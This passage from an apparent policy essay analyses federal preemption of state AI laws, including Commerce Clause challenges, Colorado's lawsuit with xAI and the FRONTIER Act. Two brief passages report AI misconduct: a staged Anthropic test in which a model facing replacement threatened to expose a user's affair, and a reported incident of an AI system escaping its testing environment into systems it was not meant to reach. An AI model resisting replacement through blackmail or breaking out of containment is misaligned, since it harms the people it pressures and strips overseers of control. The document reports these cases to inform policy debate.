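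The company would have difficulty leaving New York. It could block New Yorkers from its chatbot, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. Perault and Ramaswamy add that even a license forbidding use in New York might not protect the company, because users could easily ignore the ban. Their claim that "every open source AI model developer" would have to comply is overstated, though, because the bill had a training-cost threshold, which they discuss themselves.

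The company could not separate its production either. It has one model and one set of tests, and a safety protocol that covered only the risks in New York would probably violate the statute. Pork producers can separate their production in principle, but the difference may not hold in practice. Kavanaugh wrote that separating pigs by destination was "practically all but impossible" and that many producers could not afford to leave the California market. The pork producers' challenge failed anyway. A company that writes one protocol to New York's standard can also use it everywhere, unless another state requires something incompatible.

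Raising prices is the remaining way to limit costs. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that the leading models all come in free versions, so "there is simply no price to raise." They admit that a judge might treat giving a product away as another preferred way of doing business, which the Commerce Clause does not protect. They warn that New York could then end free access for every American. But a company that has spent $150 million on training seems unlikely to drop a free product because it has to document its tests.

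Perault and Ramaswamy do not estimate RAISE's costs, and the Court in *Ross* let stand a law that the producers said would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A New York court would also have to consider RAISE's benefits. Because *Pike* refers to "putative" benefits, the state would not need to prove that the law had already prevented a disaster. Perault and Ramaswamy accept that a judge who took the sponsors' safety claims at face value might find the benefits significant.

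They doubt those claims. They write that the bill only adds costly procedures and does nothing to strengthen protection against unsafe AI. Yet they also warn that its safeguards provision could keep an open model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm off the market, which would be a protection against unsafe AI.

As non-economic harms, they argue that assessing catastrophic risks could distract small developers from more routine safety problems, and that forced disclosures burden speech. The law on such harms is unsettled. In *Ross*, the four dissenters would have counted harm to animal welfare and industry practice, three justices objected, and Sotomayor and Kagan did not join either side on this point.

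The flow-of-commerce factor supports their argument least. A truck may have to change its equipment to cross a state line, but RAISE would not stop a model at New York's border.

New York would probably have won against a developer with customers in the state. A challenge from the Washington company would have been harder to defeat, especially if it had forbidden use of its model in New York.

The law that Governor Hochul signed is harder to challenge. Its revenue test would exempt the Washington company from the main duties. The larger developers that still have those duties are much more likely to do business in New York, so few could claim to have no connection to the state. Two of the original objections still apply. A company cannot limit its disclosures to one state, and the revenue test counts money earned elsewhere.

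The case against California's AB 1018 also has weaknesses. The proposal would require developers to evaluate whether their systems are likely to affect some groups worse than others, submit to outside audits and put an employee in charge of compliance. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a legislative estimate that it could cost "hundreds of millions of dollars annually statewide." But that estimate is for local government agencies in California, and their spending is not a burden on other states.

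They also note that AB 1018 is not limited to developers or sales in California, and they infer that a Washington developer with no business in California could be liable. The inference is shaky, because courts often presume that a state statute applies only within the state unless the legislature clearly says otherwise.

### The missing evidence

In April 2026, Ramaswamy and Perault conceded a problem with their own theory in *The Evidence Gap*. They wrote that courts applying *Pike* must weigh costs against benefits, but "judges have almost nothing to work with." It is also unclear how far costs must exceed benefits. They asked whether $2 of cost for every $1 of benefit would be "clearly excessive," or whether it would take $3 or $4.

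They expected courts to mistakenly uphold some costly laws and strike down some useful ones. But gaps in the evidence should mostly help the states, because the challenger has to show that a law's burden is excessive.

Their proposals would produce evidence before a case reaches court. Every state AI bill would come with a statement estimating its costs, describing the harm it addresses, and listing the milder options that lawmakers rejected. After enactment, an official body would check those predictions every six to twelve months. Companies could report their compliance costs anonymously to the Commerce Department.

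The federal Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews the costs and benefits of federal rules, would also review those of some state laws. The government would then submit the results to courts in statements of interest, which are filings by governments that are not parties to a case. The attorney general of the state that passed the law could file one on its benefits, and attorneys general of other states could file statements on the costs it imposes on their residents.

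Most of this would be useful whatever one thinks of state AI laws. The exception is the federal reviews, which would cover only laws that the Attorney General or the Commerce Secretary had identified as potentially too burdensome. An administration that opposes state regulation would therefore choose which laws to examine.

Better data would also not resolve Gorsuch's main objection, which is that courts cannot weigh economic costs against moral benefits. He compared this to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy, a question that more precise measurements would not answer. Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledge the difficulty and suggest training judges in cost-benefit analysis. Six justices in *Ross* thought courts could make such comparisons, so the objection does not rule out these challenges, but it makes their outcomes hard to predict.

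### The executive order and the Colorado lawsuit

By then the Commerce Clause argument was federal policy. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws. It also told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws under the Commerce Clause and on other grounds, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. An executive order cannot void a state law under the Commerce Clause, so the task force would have to persuade judges to do so.

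Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued first, asking a federal court on April 9, 2026, to block Colorado's SB 205, which was due to take effect on June 30. The law required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters, and to disclose the risks. xAI claimed that the law violated the First Amendment, was too vague, and denied equal protection by exempting efforts to increase diversity. Two other counts relied on the Commerce Clause.

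The extraterritoriality count is the better of the two. SB 205 protected any "Colorado resident," wherever that person was. xAI gave the example of a Coloradan who visits a clinic in another state, where a health care company with no Colorado office uses xAI's model, Grok, to help make a medical decision. xAI could be liable in Colorado for that decision even though everything happened elsewhere.

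Perault and Ramaswamy had said that the law contained no provision limiting it to conduct or sales in Colorado, and the example supports them. But the law did require some connection to the state, because it defined a developer as a person "doing business" in Colorado. xAI has customers there, so it could not easily deny a connection to the state. Its stronger argument is that the particular transaction has no connection to Colorado.

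The *Pike* count illustrates the evidence problem. xAI argued that it would have to change Grok nationwide and perhaps retrain it, but gave no dollar figure. As evidence of the wider burden, it quoted White House statements about the AI race and the Colorado attorney general's remark that the law was "really problematic." On the law's benefits, xAI pointed out that the legislature had made no findings that AI systems were causing discrimination, and that state and federal law already prohibited it. This is the most persuasive part of the count, and it is close to Perault's argument for enforcing existing law.

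The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order. The department argued on equal protection grounds, objecting that Colorado made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex while exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". Its intervention therefore did not test Perault and Ramaswamy's theory, which concerns interstate commerce.

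Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed to hold off enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the arrangement on April 27. The legislature then replaced SB 205 before any court had ruled on it. While the replacement bill awaited the governor's action, Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* described it as narrower and more reliant on disclosure. The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

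The lawsuit is still pending because the April order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction, and Weiser cannot enforce the law against conduct that occurs before the court decides that request or in the two weeks after. As of mid-November 2026, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows no such request and no ruling on the merits.

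xAI's next suit did not raise the Commerce Clause at all. In July it challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, relying only on the First Amendment. On September 4 a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and did not discuss whether its claim was likely to succeed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day.

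## The case made by state officials and safety advocates

State officials of both parties led the opposition to the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing it in May 2025. A letter from 260 state legislators, representing all 50 states, followed on June 3. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, a press release from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Seventeen Republican governors (2025) asked congressional leaders on June 27 to strip the provision from a bill the governors otherwise praised.

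ARI, Common Sense, Encode and other advocacy groups organized the legislators' letter, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The country has more than 7,000 state legislators, so 260 signatures are weak evidence of what most of them thought. But 130 Republican legislators and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium, so its supporters could not dismiss the opposition as a Democratic project.

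### Lost protections and no federal law to replace them

The governors were mainly defending laws their states had already passed. Arkansas had protected people against unauthorized use of their likeness and banned sexually explicit AI images of real people. Utah required companies to disclose when a customer was dealing with AI. The governors wrote that such protections would have to wait ten years for "some as-yet-unwritten regulations to come from Congress."

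The legislators doubted that Congress would write any AI rules, citing "the long absence of federal action" on privacy and social media. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made a similar objection in a *New York Times* op-ed that June. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reports that he warned of "the worst of both worlds," in which states could not act and the country had no national policy as a backstop.

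The governors wrote that states would lose the right to regulate AI "in any way." This was an overstatement, because the moratorium had an exception for generally applicable laws. Perault's main reply is that such laws already cover AI. That answers the objection for much harmful conduct, since a swindler who clones someone's voice is still committing fraud, but not for Utah's disclosure rule, which has no older equivalent.

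Perault had also suggested that states could regulate later, after a learning period. But a moratorium would have given Congress less reason to act in the meantime. Companies may accept a federal law to escape many state rules, and without such rules they have little to gain from one. a16z published its detailed proposal for federal rules five months after the moratorium failed. The timing fits this account but does not prove it, because the firm had favored a federal framework since February.

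Some opponents were open to preemption if it came with a federal framework. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, conceded in a letter to Congress that without federal action, the country risks a "patchwork quilt" of state rules, but he objected to a broad moratorium "in the absence of a substantive federal framework." ARI's president, Brad Carson, said there was "room for a debate" on preempting a targeted set of state laws if Congress also passed a federal framework.

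### States as laboratories

Both the legislators and the governors called states "laboratories of democracy." The idea comes from a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." The legislators added that state and local governments respond to new problems faster than Congress does.

Perault's argument about national markets challenges Brandeis's condition. If New York changes how a company tests its only model, users in Ohio get the results of New York's experiment too. This argument is good when a law concerns development but much weaker when it concerns use, because Illinois can regulate how Illinois employers use hiring software without changing anything for employers in Ohio. Perault would leave most laws on use to the states anyway, so on this point the legislators disagreed more with the House text than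 with him.

Another problem is the missing evidence that Ramaswamy and Perault complain about, since a state learns little from an experiment if nobody measures the results. Colorado replaced its AI law before the law took effect, in response to objections and a lawsuit. The state arguably corrected a mistake without help from Congress, but it had no data on whether the law reduced discrimination.

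New York is a better example for the states because Governor Hochul's amendments brought the RAISE Act close to California's SB 53. The second state to act learned from the first, which reduced the differences between state laws. States have also continued to pass laws. Six months after President Trump warned them not to regulate AI, they were increasingly doing so, with more targeted bills, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

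### Ten years

Amodei called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument." He thought that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off." The governors expected AI to alter industries and jobs substantially over the same decade, and they did not want to wait that long.

Supporters of preemption mostly conceded this point. Perault's February 2025 post had set no time limit on preemption, but Senator Cruz accepted a five-year limit in his failed deal, and a 2026 House draft proposed three years.

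A shorter term meets the objection if it actually ends. Congress originally passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which supporters often cited as a precedent, as a three-year ban. It then renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. State officials therefore had reason to worry about a "temporary pause" of any length.

### Risks that arise before release

The safety advocates' most distinctive argument is that things can go wrong while a company is still building or testing a model. Amodei described an experiment in which a person told an Anthropic model that a newer one would soon replace it. The model had access to the person's emails and threatened to reveal his affair unless he called off the replacement.

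Anthropic staged that scenario, so it is evidence of what the model could do, not of blackmail in ordinary use. It matters here because the user was the victim and nobody was misusing the model, whereas a law against harmful use is written for cases in which a user does something wrong.

In July 2026 Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, described a later incident that was not staged in this way. She said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Obernolte's office, that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems "it was never supposed to touch." She did not name the developer. Rules on how customers may use a model would not have prevented the escape.

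Perault's reply to Nathan Labenz, that the law generally punishes harm after it happens, does not address the risk of losing control of a model. His own proposal to have Congress regulate development is a better answer. That risk is a reason to regulate development, but it does not show that California should do it. A disaster would affect other states too, and the federal government knows far more about biological weapons and cyberattacks than any state does.

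Amodei more or less accepts this. He wanted a federal standard requiring developers to publish how they test their models and how they address the risks they find. He wrote that state laws could follow the same approach until the national standard replaced them. He therefore disagrees with a16z mainly about what a federal law should require, since the disclosures in the firm's roadmap leave out safety tests.

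### The charge of self-interest

Public Citizen called the moratorium a "thinly veiled gift to Big Tech companies" in *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers' Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. The charge against a16z is a little different, because the firm says it speaks for Little Tech but has also invested in larger companies, including OpenAI, Mistral and xAI. xAI later challenged Colorado's law, partly on grounds Perault and Ramaswamy had set out seven months earlier. That shows a common interest, but not that a16z was involved in the lawsuit.

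The firm was also a founding backer of Leading the Future, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the group was starting with more than $100 million. It favors one national AI policy over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

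The firm answers that its funds run for 10 to 20 years, so it needs durable markets. This is a fair reply to the claim that it only wants quick profits. An investor with a long horizon has good reason to prevent scandals that would turn customers or voters against AI. It has less reason to worry about harm to people who are not customers, such as job applicants whom an employer's software wrongly rejects. A long horizon also adds little reason to guard against rare disasters, because an investor can lose only what it put in, however large the damage.

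Critics make a similar charge against Anthropic. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulation would benefit Anthropic and other rich incumbents because they can afford to comply. Anthropic also spends money on politics, including $20 million in February 2026 for Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI regulation. Exemptions for small developers, like those in SB 53, weaken the claim that such rules would shut out competitors, but Anthropic still has an interest in shaping the rules.

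Interests like these are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't determine whether its arguments are sound. The state officials are harder to discount because most of them had no AI company to protect. They did have an interest in keeping their own power, however, and governors of either party seldom ask Congress to reduce it.

### What preemption should be traded for

In mid-November 2025, four months after the Senate vote, Republican leaders were again "shopping language" to block enforcement of state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They were likely to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

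Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties urged congressional leaders on November 25 to reject a moratorium on state AI laws, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). A letter released by Rep. Matsui's office (2025) the next day opposed including one in the defense bill. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, instead asked Congress for "a strong federal floor of protections." The defense bill became law in December without a moratorium, and Trump then turned to an executive order.

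An executive order could not take the place of a statute, so the White House sent Congress a legislative framework on March 20, 2026. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Under the framework, Congress would preempt state laws on developers' liability, shield developers from lawsuits and avoid creating a new rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that venture capitalists and the tech industry praised the framework, while lawmakers in states with strong AI laws criticized it.

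The White House sought broader preemption on liability than a16z's roadmap, which would have preserved tort claims under state law. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the White House framework offered some federal policy in return for preemption, but it included little federal safety regulation to replace the safety rules states would give up. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection."

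In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had backed the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious offer of a trade in a 269-page discussion draft released on June 4, 2026. The draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, made the most powerful developers open their models to outside scrutiny, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

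Safety groups objected to the draft bill's terms, but some were open to trading preemption for federal powers. In MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, ARI's Carson said the draft would turn the floor that states had built "into a federal ceiling." LawAI, a legal research group, said Congress should not pass the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step."

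State legislators were less flexible. In a June 16 letter, 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove preemption from the plan altogether, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). ARI also organized this letter, and 51 of its signers had signed the 2025 letter, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*.

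### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan returned on July 23 with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and two cosponsors from each party. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and gives the bigger spenders more duties. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
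| --- | --- | --- |
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a federally licensed organization to assess its safety measures continuously |

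The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer used it only internally. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. This power addresses the argument about risks before release and goes well beyond the reports and safety plans that SB 53 requires.

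In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors say they have SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 in mind. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules on how people and businesses use AI, and their laws protecting minors. In a May 2026 letter, Tech Oversight (2026) and other advocates had warned that preemption could threaten laws on children's online safety. The exception for laws protecting minors largely addresses that concern.

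The dividing line is close to the one Perault has drawn since early 2025, but the federal requirements are much heavier than those in his firm's roadmap. Developers would have to publish risk assessments, and large developers would also have to let outsiders check their work. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, presented the size tiers as protection for startups, which is the firm's usual concern.

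*The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations but does not explain what counts as new. A court could hold that SB 53, which is already in force, imposes no new obligations, although the sponsors clearly intend the opposite.

The ban on state incident reporting also seems to cover more than the federal duty that replaces it. The federal duty applies to developers of frontier models, whereas the ban mentions incidents involving any "AI model." If the ban is read literally, a state could not require the developer of a smaller model to report a serious safety failure, and federal law would not require it either. A judge might avoid that result by pointing to the clause's heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting."

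The objection about time also applies to the FRONTIER Act. The June draft would have frozen state laws for three years, but this bill's preemption has no end date. Federal officials could raise the computing threshold as technology changes but could not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

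Americans for Responsible Innovation said in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* that the sponsors had addressed "some of the critical concerns" but that the preemption clause was still a problem. The group also objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### A Democratic House and floor preemption

The November 2026 midterms gave Democrats control of the House from January. In June, Axios wrote that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI framework rather than Trahan's deal with Obernolte. Trahan has since moved toward the deal's critics in her party. Broadband Breakfast reported that on November 19 she called for "floor preemption," which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

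A federal minimum standard that states could exceed would meet most of the state officials' objections. People in states without a frontier safety law would gain federal protection, and California could still go further than Congress. But a16z would lose most of what it wants from a federal law, because developers would have to meet the federal standard and any stricter state one. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as stricter. For example, a state law that required faster incident reports than the federal law but no outside audits would be more protective in one respect and less in another.

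House Democrats could pass such a bill on their own, but the Senate would also have to pass it, and a president who has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard would have to sign it unless Congress overrode his veto. Republicans who want a ceiling will need Democratic votes in the House. H.R. 9925 was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
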